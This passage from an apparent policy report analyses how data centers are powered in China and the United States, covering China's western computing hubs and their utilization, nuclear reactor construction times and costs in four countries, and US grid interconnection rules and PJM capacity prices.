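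At those percentages, a park of data centers that draws a constant 100 MW needs about 400 MW of solar panels if it uses only the minimum 60% of their output. The park uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, and 30% of that is 263 million. To supply that much, the panels have to generate 438 million kilowatt-hours, at the Chinese average of 1,088 full-power hours a year. The other 70% of the park's electricity still comes from the public grid, much of it at night, so the park needs a grid connection about as large as if it had no panels. Green direct connection can make power cheaper and use up surplus solar output, but it does little to reduce the need for firm capacity.

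The 80% renewable rule is also looser than it sounds because operators mostly comply by buying green certificates, according to Energy Connects, and these do not require a physical link to a wind or solar farm. Provinces have their own reason to promote direct connection. The August plan requires grids to use at least 95%, 90% or 85% of wind and solar output, depending on the region, but it does not count discarded output at direct-connection projects. A province can therefore improve its curtailment statistics by attaching solar farms to data centers, even if the data centers cannot use all the power.

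Investor enthusiasm has outpaced the physical projects. In May 2026 the state-owned utility Datang started up a 500 MW solar plant beside a cloud computing park in Zhongwei, Ningxia, and its shares rose more than 130% in a month. The company issued eight warnings that it only generated power there and had no combined computing and power project in operation. Zhao and colleagues write that the solar plant and a 1.5 GW wind farm due in late 2026 should lower the park's electricity price to 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about 20% below the local average.

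In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, Centrin Data opened a computing base in July 2025 with its own wind, solar and batteries, which supply it with 848 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 97 MW. The city is also planning a park in which the local government would develop wind and solar power and distribute it to all the data centers. Officials told Xinhua that the surrounding area has room for 10 GW of generating capacity, enough to produce more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year (*Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*, 2026). That equals 3,000 hours a year at full power, nearly three times the average for Chinese solar farms, so the estimate assumes mostly wind turbines at a very windy site.

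### Subsidies for less efficient chips

Local governments also use cheap power to make up for weaker chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting the electricity bills of large data centers by up to half if they ran on Chinese chips. Beijing had barred the country's technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, which according to Il Sole 24 Ore raised power costs for companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Several groups complained to regulators. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, sees the discounts as Beijing's attempt to exploit one of its few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure.

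Chinese chips are 30 to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, a reduced-performance chip made for the Chinese market, according to the same newspaper report as relayed by Wccftech. If that means 30 to 50% less computing per watt, a data center using them needs 1.43 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work. The largest discount, which halves the price of electricity, would bring the bill to 71% of what it would be with H20s for the most efficient Chinese chips and 100% for the least efficient.

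For a site drawing 1 GW all year at 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a 50% discount on electricity is worth about 1.6 billion yuan ($235 million) a year. That is small compared with the cost of the chips but a lot for a poor province to give away annually. The discount also doesn't supply the extra power that less efficient chips need. A site with chips half as efficient needs twice the power for the same computing, which only a region with spare generation and a large enough substation can supply.

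Companies' complaints about their electricity bills suggest that demand for data centers is not weak, because a company with idle chips has little reason to lobby about power costs. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), instead treats the subsidies as further evidence of weak demand.

### Which targets China met

Eastern Data, Western Computing set off a building boom that the central government did not fully control. Reuters reviewed government procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024 (Malay Mail, 2025). The state invested another 12.4 billion by July 2025, most of it in Xinjiang, which is not one of the plan's eight hubs. A project manager at a server supplier said that investors and local governments expected state buyers to appear, and built without considering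 what the market needed.

Provinces duplicated each other's work. Shandong and Guizhou already had their own expansion plans when the national programme began. Shaanxi, which Beijing had not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centers in the hope of becoming one. Guizhou, the programme's showpiece, has yet to profit from its data centers despite heavy subsidies, and has large debts and a corruption problem in its big data industry, according to The Strategist. Xi Jinping rebuked local officials at a high-level Party meeting for pursuing AI, computing power and electric cars all at once, asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?"

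Local governments and investors cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. The NDRC began a nationwide review, tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March 2025 and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that a new project would need a contract with a buyer for its computing power and a minimum rate of use.

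Another rule forbids new large data centers in cities where existing ones run below 50% utilization. The Strategist lists this rule among Beijing's responses to the glut, but the government notice it links to dates from December 2021, before the boom, and the rule did not prevent the overbuilding.

| Goal | Target | Result | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity | 200 exaflops by 2023 | 268 exaflops by 2024 | The Strategist |
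| Average PUE | Below 1.5 by end of 2025 | 1.48 by end of 2023 | Yuan |
| Grid investment, 2021–2025 | Original budget | 24% above budget | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Renewable share at new hub projects | At least 80% | Over 65% at the Zhongwei park, 85% at Horinger | Zhao and colleagues; *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* |
| Network delay | At most 20 milliseconds by 2025 | Many western sites slower; 4.2 milliseconds from Ulanqab to Beijing | Malay Mail; Zhao and colleagues |
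| Use of data center capacity | At least 60% by end of 2025 | 20 to 30% in mid-2025 | Malay Mail |

An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops. The total in the first row counts higher-precision operations than the AI computing figures, so the two are not comparable. The renewable shares cover whole parks or zones, including older buildings that the 80% rule does not bind. Officials did well on total capacity, efficiency and grid investment, which they could improve by building and spending. Many western sites missed the target for network delay. Data center use, which depended on finding customers, fell furthest short.

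### What the 20 to 30% figure measures

Critics of Chinese planning rely heavily on the 20 to 30% figure, which four unnamed sources gave Reuters in July 2025 as an estimate for the state-backed building boom in general. The Strategist repeated it ten months later, in May 2026, as a low point for some western centers.

"Utilisation" can also mean either the share of a building's racks that hold rented equipment or the share of the time that the chips in them are working. If customers rent 600 of 1,000 racks and keep their machines busy 30% of the time, the building is 60% full but only 18% used. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a government research center's finding that the processors in privately held servers were less than 5% busy. That figure covers ordinary office computers and servers as well as AI, so it is not comparable to a 60% target for rack space.

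Electricity consumption gives a rough check on how much of China's data center capacity is in use. Computing used 196 billion kilowatt-hours in China in 2025, according to the government think tank that Zhao and colleagues cite. That is an average draw of 22 GW, or about 70% of the 32 GW of data center capacity that Rystad counted at the end of the year. Rystad's lower estimate of consumption, 1.2% of national demand, gives 44%. The two counts may cover different buildings, and idle servers also draw power, so the share of capacity doing useful work must be lower. But a national fleet with 20 to 30% of its capacity in use would be unlikely to draw this much power. The 20 to 30% figure more likely describes the small, state-backed centers that local governments rushed to build.

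Those centers were also a small part of the industry by value. The government purchases that Reuters counted from 2023 to July 2025 total 39.5 billion yuan, less than $6 billion. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Procurement documents miss some state spending, but probably not enough to close the gap.

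### Growth around Ulanqab

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours for computing in 2025 and expects to use about 9 billion in 2026, which would raise the average draw from about 490 MW to just over 1 GW. One development zone there has 22 computing projects under construction, with nearly 30,000 workers on site. Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops of computing capacity by August 2026, almost four times as much as two years earlier. In neighboring Datong, a coal city, computing used more than 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, up about 40%, and overtook the coal industry in electricity use.

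Computing has moved inland fastest to cities within easy reach of Beijing, such as Ulanqab, about 300 km away, and Datong, which is closer. Their success is therefore weak evidence about Xinjiang, and it does little to answer the analyst Charlie Chai's objection that building data centers in remote western provinces made no economic sense. Distance should matter least for training, but an executive at a computing company told Caixin that sending training data from east to west over the network could take months and that companies sometimes ship hard drives instead. Transfers that long seem unlikely for text, since 100 trillion tokens take up about 400 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line could carry in about four days. Video takes up far more space, and some western sites have poor connections, so transfers could take longer in those cases.

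Locally announced capacity far exceeds consumption. Ulanqab has signed contracts for more than 5 million standard racks. At 2.5 kilowatts each, the size Chinese statistics assume, they would draw 12.5 GW, about 12 times the city's expected average for 2026. The energy company Envision said in August that its newly finished building there could deliver at least 1 million petaflops. That is nearly three times the capacity of all Inner Mongolia that month, so the figure can only be what the building might eventually hold. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) says that the AI company DeepSeek has discussed with the city a site, reportedly of about 1 GW, that neither side has committed to. For now DeepSeek rents a limited amount of equipment from local providers.

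### Failed planning or a head start

ASPI's article concludes that the programme failed. Provincial rivalry produced redundant centres with incompatible chips, poor network lines and too few skilled workers, and many may never recover their costs. Everlyn and colleagues, who track more than 1,000 Chinese facilities for the research firm SemiAnalysis, agree that vacancy is high but also find a shortage of AI capacity. They argue that Chinese developers built for many small tenants before AI companies arrived with different needs. Developers can now deliver a 100 MW facility in under 12 months, and ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the country's capacity, nearly all of which it rents.

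High vacancy and a shortage can coexist because the empty data halls weren't built for AI chips. A standard Chinese rack draws 2.5 kilowatts, while a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws 132, so a hall designed for standard racks needs new power equipment and cooling before it can hold the Nvidia ones. Empty halls from 2022 are therefore poor evidence that China has too much AI capacity. But they also gave AI companies less of a head start than the optimistic account implies, which is probably why there is so much construction in Ulanqab. In Inner Mongolia, those companies found wind power, land, fiber to Beijing and a grid company willing to build. Electricity planning seems to have succeeded, while much of the local planning of computing was a waste.

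Dong Zhu, Dong Siying and Ma Pengfei (2026) treated the programme's launch as a natural experiment, using data on Chinese listed companies from 2014 to 2023. They found that it increased the companies' use of data, helped regional growth and lowered carbon intensity. They measured data use by running language models over policy documents and the management sections of annual reports, so the result partly reflects how companies described themselves after the government had announced a priority. Their data also end before the worst of the glut and before the surge in AI construction.

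Better data could settle most of the dispute. The most useful would be the share of its contracted power that each site draws, sorted by the year the building opened. If early overbuilding gave AI a head start, the halls finished between 2022 and 2024 should have filled up by now, and their draw per rack should have risen as AI equipment replaced ordinary servers. If those halls still draw little power while new ones nearby fill up, the money was wasted. Chip deliveries by site would also help, because a hall that has paying customers but no chips to install draws as little power as a hall that nobody wants. The grid companies already have the meter readings, and the new five-year plan provides for a national platform to monitor computing capacity, but the government has not published power use or chip deliveries by site.

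## Reactor building and nuclear power for data centers in four countries

State energy planning should be most useful for nuclear power, because a reactor takes longer to build than almost anything else on a grid, and a country that waits for demand before ordering one will get the electricity years late. In July 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, approved eight more reactors. China has approved 49 since 2022 (Lin, 2026, *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion*), compared with four to six a year from 2019 to 2021 (World Nuclear News, *China approves 11 new reactors*). It now has 64 reactors with 64 GW of capacity and is building 37 more with about 42 GW (IntelliNews, *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*). In mid-2025, nobody in the Americas was building a reactor (pv magazine, 2025, *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global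 energy landscape*).

Reactors are still a small part of China's power buildup. World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) counts three reactors connected to a grid worldwide in 2025, one of them in China. Mycle Schneider Consulting's *The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025* (2025) counts four. On either count, reactors made up at most a few gigawatts of the 543 GW that China added that year.

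### Building times and costs

| Country | Large reactors under construction | Example of a recent build | First concrete to grid | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 37 | Zhangzhou 2 | 62 months | About $2,300 (budget for the 2026 approvals) |
| United States | None | Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | About 10 years each | About $16,500 |
| France | None | Flamanville 3 | 17 years | About €8,100 in 2015 prices, without interest |
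| United Arab Emirates | None | Barakah 1 to 4 | 8 to 9 years each | About $4,400 to $5,700 |

Zhangzhou 2 was built fairly quickly even for China. Chinese reactors took six years to build on average between 2012 and 2021, compared with nine worldwide, according to US government figures in Asianet Newsable's *China's nuclear capacity surged 76% from 2016-2024*.

The table gives the Chinese cost as 160 billion yuan ($23.7 billion) for the eight units approved in July, six of about 1.2 GW and two of about 1.5 GW. This is a budget, and reactor budgets should be treated with caution. But it works out to about $2,300 per kilowatt, close to the $2,000 that The B1M, a construction news site, gives for Chinese plants, which is about half of what France typically pays. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, collected costs plant by plant and found that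 China had halved them over two decades and then held them steady. The cost of Vogtle rose from an estimated $14 billion to $36.8 billion, according to Portfolio Pplus' *The 15-Year Nuclear Construction Gap*.

State finance explains part of the gap. Nye, in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, credits low government bond yields, tax rebates and long-term power contracts with cutting the cost of capital for China's state-owned developers. Interest weighs heavily on a reactor because it earns nothing until it runs. If a builder spends evenly over T years and pays interest at a yearly rate r, the final bill exceeds the construction cost by the factor

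((1 + r)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + r))

The factor is 1.08 at 3% over five years, which is roughly the Chinese situation, and 1.51 at 8% over ten years, a plausible American case. Dividing the table's figures by these factors leaves about $2,150 per kilowatt for the new Chinese units and $11,000 for Vogtle. Removing the effect of China's lower interest rates and faster construction thus reduces the cost ratio from about seven to about five. Lower Chinese wages must account for some of the remaining gap, and the rest comes from differences in how the two countries build.

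China builds the same reactor designs repeatedly. Ten Hualong One reactors are operating, including some abroad, and another 37 have approval, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors*. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body with an interest in steady orders, argues that such orders let suppliers keep skilled workers and invest in factories, and let regulators and project teams apply what they learned on the last unit. Liu and colleagues' own summary, Deep Policy Lab's *Nature Comment* (2025), also cites domestic manufacture of components. Their chart shows costs falling as the domestic share rises, but that share grew while China was also gaining experience and standardizing its designs, so the chart doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

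The first Chinese and American units of the AP1000, an American design, give a cleaner comparison. Sanmen 1 in China took nine years to build and Vogtle 3 in the United States took ten, so state money and a large workforce saved China little time on a design that nobody had built before. China then ordered more of them, and the state-owned company SPIC now plans 56 months for its next pair. American utilities ordered none after Vogtle, and the crews moved on to other work.

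France's reactor costs rose in the 1970s and 1980s even though it had a state utility, standard designs and a large workforce. It then started no new reactors from 1991 until work began on Flamanville 3 in 2007. The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear industry but did better than France or the United States by hiring a South Korean consortium that had been building reactors at home for decades. Keeping such a workforce depends on continued government orders, and the World Nuclear Association reports that weaker political support earlier this decade delayed South Korea's own programme.

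### Restarts, upgrades and new orders in the United States

American companies can get nuclear power sooner by reopening closed plants. The Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) describes three such projects totaling 2.25 GW: Palisades in Michigan, the Crane unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Duane Arnold in Iowa. The federal government is lending up to $4.4 billion for them. That is almost $2,000 per kilowatt, nearly the price of a new Chinese reactor, and it doesn't include the owners' own money. No commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began to decommission it.

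Palisades, an 805 MW plant that closed in 2022, is furthest along. Its owner, Holtec, missed a 2025 target and then aimed for February or March 2026 (Camacho, 2026, *Michigan nuclear plant operator delays restart*). Workers began loading fuel in late August, stopped in September when a fuel assembly tilted out of position, and retrieved it with a machine that engineers designed and built in two weeks. By 30 November, all 204 assemblies were in place and the reactor was in cold shutdown, with its coolant at atmospheric pressure and below 93°C (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*). Holtec still has to finish testing, heat and pressurize the coolant, start the chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power in steps. In late October, the energy secretary forecast a restart before the end of the year (Combs, 2026, *Palisades power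 plant to restart before end of year*), but with a month left for these steps, early 2027 looks more likely.

The 835 MW Crane unit closed in 2019. Its owner, Constellation, says work is ahead of schedule for a 2027 restart, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the output for 20 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its environmental review in September 2026, but Constellation has also asked it for an exemption and three changes to the plant's license, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Even a plant that once fed the grid can have trouble reconnecting. Federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to Crane from a plant it owns in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

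Duane Arnold accounts for the remaining 0.6 GW or so. Google has contracted for most of its power. When the owner, NextEra, announced the deal, it planned to reopen the plant in early 2029. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that the owners could restore these plants if they spent enough on safety, but he thinks they are not doing so. Few other closed American reactors are intact enough to reopen.

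Another source is the uprate, an upgrade that increases a running reactor's output, often with new turbines. Google and Constellation have a $4.3 billion deal to add 890 MW through uprates, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*. That is about $4,800 per kilowatt, twice the cost of new capacity in China and less than a third of the cost of Vogtle. In October 2026, Constellation secured a conditional federal loan of up to $5 billion for uprates and modernization at its plants in Illinois, Maryland and Pennsylvania, according to World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026).

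Other contracts are for power from plants that were already running. Amazon has signed for up to 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, and Meta for the 1.1 GW output of the Clinton plant in Illinois. Such a contract can help by keeping an unprofitable reactor open, but if the plant would have run anyway, the contract adds no generation or firm capacity to the grid, and the plant's former customers have to find power elsewhere.

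New large reactors will take much longer. President Trump ordered in 2025 that ten be under construction by 2030. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) conditionally committed to lend $17.5 billion for the parts of up to ten AP1000s that take longest to make. Officials say this could save up to three years. Westinghouse, which owns the design, and a utility would jointly own each project and put in $500 million apiece before drawing on the loan, according to EnergyTech's *DOE Backs Westinghouse through $17.5B Loan*. Officials expect the reactors to be running in the mid-2030s, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE Announces $17.5 Billion In Loans For 10 New Nuclear Reactors*.

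Like China's program, the plan combines a single design, a batch order and public credit. But the loan comes to $1.75 billion per reactor, about a tenth of what each Vogtle unit cost. The utilities still have to finance the rest and train crews, and the World Nuclear Association warns that countries with many operating reactors should not assume they have the skills to build new ones.

Smaller reactors might come sooner. Holtec's chief executive expects two 300 MW units at Palisades to produce power by 2031, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Palisades* (2026). The NRC (2026) has issued three construction permits for advanced reactors this year. But nobody has built Holtec's design yet, and first units have a poor record in every country in the table.

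### France and the United Arab Emirates as AI sites

France could host several large clusters without building a reactor. Its net electricity exports were about 90 TWh in both 2024 and 2025, according to its grid operator, RTE. That averages about 10 GW, enough for ten one-gigawatt sites. The surplus shrinks on cold evenings, when French households turn on electric heaters, so a data center that runs around the clock could not count on all of it. Because many French reactors share a design, a single flaw can also eliminate the surplus for months. In 2022 the state utility, EDF, found corrosion in reactors of the same design and shut many of them for repairs, and France became a net importer.

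In early 2025 EDF offered data center developers four sites on its own land, with 2 GW of grid connections between them. One of them, at Montereau near Paris, used to hold a fossil-fuel plant. Such sites are attractive mainly for their existing connections. Being near a reactor matters little because about two-thirds of the electricity on the national grid is nuclear. *From Chips to Grids*, a study by the Berlin think tank interface, describes multi-year connection queues in Europe that have delayed large projects or sent them elsewhere. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) cite France's ready sites among the policies that speed up construction, but they expect France's gigawatt projects to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

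Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major data center in the United Arab Emirates takes about 22 months from project approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The government and the Emirati company G42 plan a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi that includes a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI called Stargate UAE. The Barakah nuclear plant, in the same emirate but far west of the capital, has a capacity of 5.6 GW and supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity.

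Barakah cannot supply the campus as well as its present customers. At 90% output it delivers about 5 GW, all of which the campus would need once complete. Gas or solar would have to replace any power diverted from homes and desalination plants. When officials announced the campus in 2025, they said it would run on nuclear, solar and gas power but did not say how much each would supply. The most likely new source of steady power is a solar and battery project in Abu Dhabi that its developer, Masdar, designed to deliver 1 GW day and night from 2027. Planning helped because Barakah frees gas that the country would otherwise burn, but the expansion depends on plants that take two or three years to build.

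Data center construction in the Emirates also depends on peace. Iran's military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE, and the 2026 war disrupted the ports that bring in building materials. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, the Emirates would fall from first to sixth of ten countries if a long conflict delayed projects by a year and raised insurance and building costs.

### Reactors for a cluster opening in 2028 or 2032

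A company that approves a large American data center now can expect to open it around the end of 2028. OpenAI had its first 147 MW at Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months. For a reactor that takes as long to build as Zhangzhou 2 to be ready by the end of 2028, construction would need to have started by October 2023. To be ready by the end of 2032, it would need to start by October 2027. At China's six-year average, construction would need to start by the end of 2022 for the first date and by the end of 2026 for the second.

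| Source of nuclear power | Available by end of 2028 | Available by end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reactors, all four countries | Yes, at the expense of other customers unless there is a surplus | Same |
| US restarts | Palisades and Crane, 1.6 GW | All three, 2.25 GW |
| US uprates | Probably a few hundred megawatts | Probably more than 1 GW |
| New reactors in China | Units begun by 2023 | All 37 now under construction, and some approved since |
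| New large reactors in the US | None | None on the official schedule |
| New small reactors in the US | None | Two at Palisades, if Holtec keeps to its date |
| New reactors in France and the Emirates | None | None |

EDF is targeting 2038 for the first of France's next reactors. If the United Arab Emirates started building a reactor now and matched the pace of its Barakah plant, it would finish around 2035.

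Few companies would wait for a reactor even if its power were free. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $550 million in lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity costs it about $440 million, which suggests that free electricity would save about the same amount.

Nuclear power's share of new supply to American AI sites is correspondingly small. Goldman Sachs expects data center demand to grow by 35 GW between 2025 and 2027. The restarts available by 2028 equal about 5% of that growth, and all three restarts and Google's uprates together would equal 9% if data centers took all of their output. The IEA estimated in 2025 that nuclear plants supplied about a fifth of the electricity that American data centers already used, gas plants more than 40%, and wind, solar and coal most of the rest. Unless technology companies buy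 much more of the existing reactors' output, nuclear's share will fall, and gas and solar will supply most of the growth.

China's share is similar. The 42 GW under construction would generate about 330 TWh a year at 90% output. The NEA's forecast for 2030 implies that China's annual electricity use will grow by about 2,700 TWh from 2025, so these reactors could cover 12% of the growth if all were finished by then, but some will not be. If data centers draw on new supply in the same proportion as other users, nuclear will provide at most a tenth of their new power. It will provide even less in the inland hubs, where new projects must buy 80% renewable power. All four sites that the State Council approved in July are on the coast, more than a thousand kilometers from the computing hubs of Gansu and Ningxia. Chinese reactors are better placed to serve Shanghai and Guangdong, where local power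 is scarcer and there are already many data centers.

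## How data centers get power in the United States

Nuclear plants will meet little of the growth in American data center demand before 2030, so a company that wants a large site has to ask a utility for a grid connection or generate its own power. In China, a state-owned grid company takes the request and builds the line. In the United States, several bodies share the decision, and in much of the country no single body is responsible for both connecting a new customer and ensuring there are enough power plants to serve it.

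### Who decides

The local utility owns the wires to the site and usually sells the power. A state commission approves the utility's prices and, in many states, decides which power plants it may build. Across much of the country, a regional grid operator manages the high-voltage network, chooses which plants run each hour, and runs the markets where utilities buy power. PJM, the largest, serves over 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale sales and interstate transmission, and must approve each grid operator's tariff, the document that sets out prices and terms of service.

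States have traditionally overseen the connection of large customers, according to E&E News' *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking*. But a gigawatt customer changes the flow of power on lines that FERC regulates, so the federal government also has a claim to authority. Texas runs its own grid, mostly outside FERC's authority. Tennessee's wholesale supplier is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation. Developers also need local permits, which some communities now refuse.

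### A gigawatt request, step by step

A company that wants 1 GW for a site in Ohio, inside PJM's territory, tells the local utility where and when it needs the power and how fast its demand will grow. The utility then arranges transmission service on the company's behalf. Engineers simulate the network with the extra gigawatt on a day of very high demand, with a line or power plant out of service, to see which equipment would overload. Some of the equipment they find necessary, such as the site's substation, serves only the new customer. The rest is network upgrades, which strengthen lines and transformers that everyone uses.

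The data center company normally pays for its own substation, but the cost of network upgrades often goes into the transmission rates that all customers in the area pay. If the data center never opens, or draws half the power it asked for, the other customers keep paying for unneeded equipment.

Construction takes the longest because a transformer takes about 33 months to arrive and a new transmission line takes four to eight years. The utility then connects the site in stages and sets conditions on how it operates. Grid operators have reason to be careful because in July 2024 a line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost at once, removing 1,500 MW of demand from the grid.

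The process has taken over 55 months for requests of 200 MW or more. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, told developers in 2024 that the largest sites might wait up to seven years.

Many requests are for projects that nobody will build. A request costs little compared with what an early connection is worth, so a developer may ask five utilities for the same gigawatt and accept whichever offer comes first. Each utility then studies a project that has at most a one in five chance of being built in its area, and a forecaster who adds up the requests counts 5 GW instead of 1 GW. When a project drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for projects behind it in the queue. In Texas, requests from large customers passed 220 GW in late 2025, more than two and a half times the state's record demand. A 2025 Texas law makes applicants of 75 MW or more pay at least $100,000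 for the first study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. The fee is trivial for a $38 billion project, so the disclosure rule probably does more to discourage duplicate requests.

New power plants wait in a separate queue. The nuclear company Oklo said its 750 MW project in Virginia would lose at least 18 months if it missed PJM's current round of studies. FERC refused to reinstate the project, Howland (2026) reported in Utility Dive (*FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*). PJM also cannot turn a customer away on the grounds that no plant exists to serve it. Its independent market monitor proposed making large loads wait in a queue until enough generation and transmission was ready, and took the issue to FERC in November 2025. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026, according to RTO Insider.

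### What federal regulators have tried to change

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider rules for the "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large loads (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections*, 2026). The White House wanted national standards, but on 18 June 2026 FERC instead issued separate orders to the six grid operators it regulates, giving each 60 days to defend its tariff or propose changes. The orders did not themselves change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

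Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) describes FERC's order to PJM, which suggests treating any new customer of 50 MW or more at a single site as a large load. Applicants would pay a non-refundable fee, make larger commitments at each stage and disclose duplicate requests. The study of an application would take no more than 60 to 90 days. The customer would also have to sign an agreement, backed by financial security, to cover the cost of the upgrades it needs, so that other customers do not pay if the project fails. Consumer advocates from five states still think the order does not settle how upgrade costs will be allocated, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

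A faster study would not remove the 33-month wait for a transformer, and two of FERC's other proposals could save more time. The first is a flexible service for customers who agree to limit their use when the grid is strained, and who may need fewer upgrades as a result. FERC ordered something similar in December 2025 for data centers built next to power plants. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that such a site can connect at once and accept interruptions until the upgrades are complete. The second proposal is a lighter study for a power plant close to a data center, for example within two substations of it. If the plant's output matches the data center's demand every hour, the pair has little effect on the rest of the grid.

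PJM had meanwhile proposed its own response to the shortage of power plants. New data centers of 50 MW or more would have to bring their own generation or be the first to lose power in a shortage, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. Many developers would have benefited, since a few hours of interruption cost far less than a year of waiting. On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan. The commissioners wrote that federal law leaves retail sales of electricity to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). They also thought the plan might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

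The decision leaves each of 13 states to decide whether and when to cut off data centers. A 2025 Texas law already requires new large customers to reduce their power use in a grid emergency. During an early heat wave, the Energy Department let PJM curtail data centers and direct those with backup generators to use them as an emergency measure, according to E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*. FERC would not approve this as a standing rule.

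The grid operators replied to FERC's June orders on 16 November, after FERC had allowed up to 90 extra days. PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible demand, customers who bring their own capacity, and cost transparency (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A year is four to six times as long as FERC suggested for loads alone. But a joint review would match customers with plants, which two separate queues cannot do, and it could spare projects like Oklo's a long wait for the next round. FERC still has to approve the proposals.

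### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM's market pays power plants for the electricity they generate and for promising to be available in a given future year. An auction sets the second payment. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity. It pays every accepted plant the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day, set where supply meets demand.

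| Year beginning June | Price ($ per MW-day) | Total cost | Part the market monitor attributes to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28.92 | $2.2 billion | Not calculated |
| 2025 | 269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026 | 329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027 | 333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |

PJM held the last of these auctions in December 2025 and fell 6.6 GW short of its target, leaving an expected reserve margin of 14.8% instead of 20%. The price also reached a legal cap, so it didn't reflect the full size of the shortage. PJM calculated that the price would have been about $530 without the cap. FERC has since extended the price limits, a floor of $175 and a cap of $325, through the 2030 delivery year, according to Energy Central.

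The market monitor reached its figures by rerunning each auction without existing or forecast data centers. It attributed to them $23.1 billion, or 49%, of the $47.2 billion total for the three years from 2025. The method is reasonable, but it treats data centers as the last demand added to a tight market and attributes the whole effect to them. Plants were also closing, and PJM had begun to count less of gas plants' capacity as reliable. Even without data centers, the 2025 bill would have been about $5.4 billion, more than twice the previous year's. Some of the forecast data centers may never open, in which case customers are already paying for speculative requests.

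High capacity prices do little to deter the companies that cause them. At the 2027 price, a site that needs 1 GW of capacity pays about $122 million a year, $111 million more than at the 2024 price. An idle site of that size costs about $630 million a month, so the annual increase equals the cost of about five days of delay. High prices are a greater burden on other customers. The $6.5 billion in capacity costs that the monitor attributes to data centers for 2027 is nearly $100 for each person in PJM's territory, although part of it reaches people through the bills of businesses and the data centers themselves.

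In January 2026 the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked PJM for an emergency auction to buy new generation, rather than wait for high prices to attract new plants, as they do in theory. PJM first scheduled the auction for March 2027. FERC's commissioners sharply criticized the date, according to Energy Central's *PJM Continues Grasping at Straws on Reliability Shortfalls*, and PJM brought the auction forward to 30 September. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* that FERC then approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and that PJM postponed the auction again.

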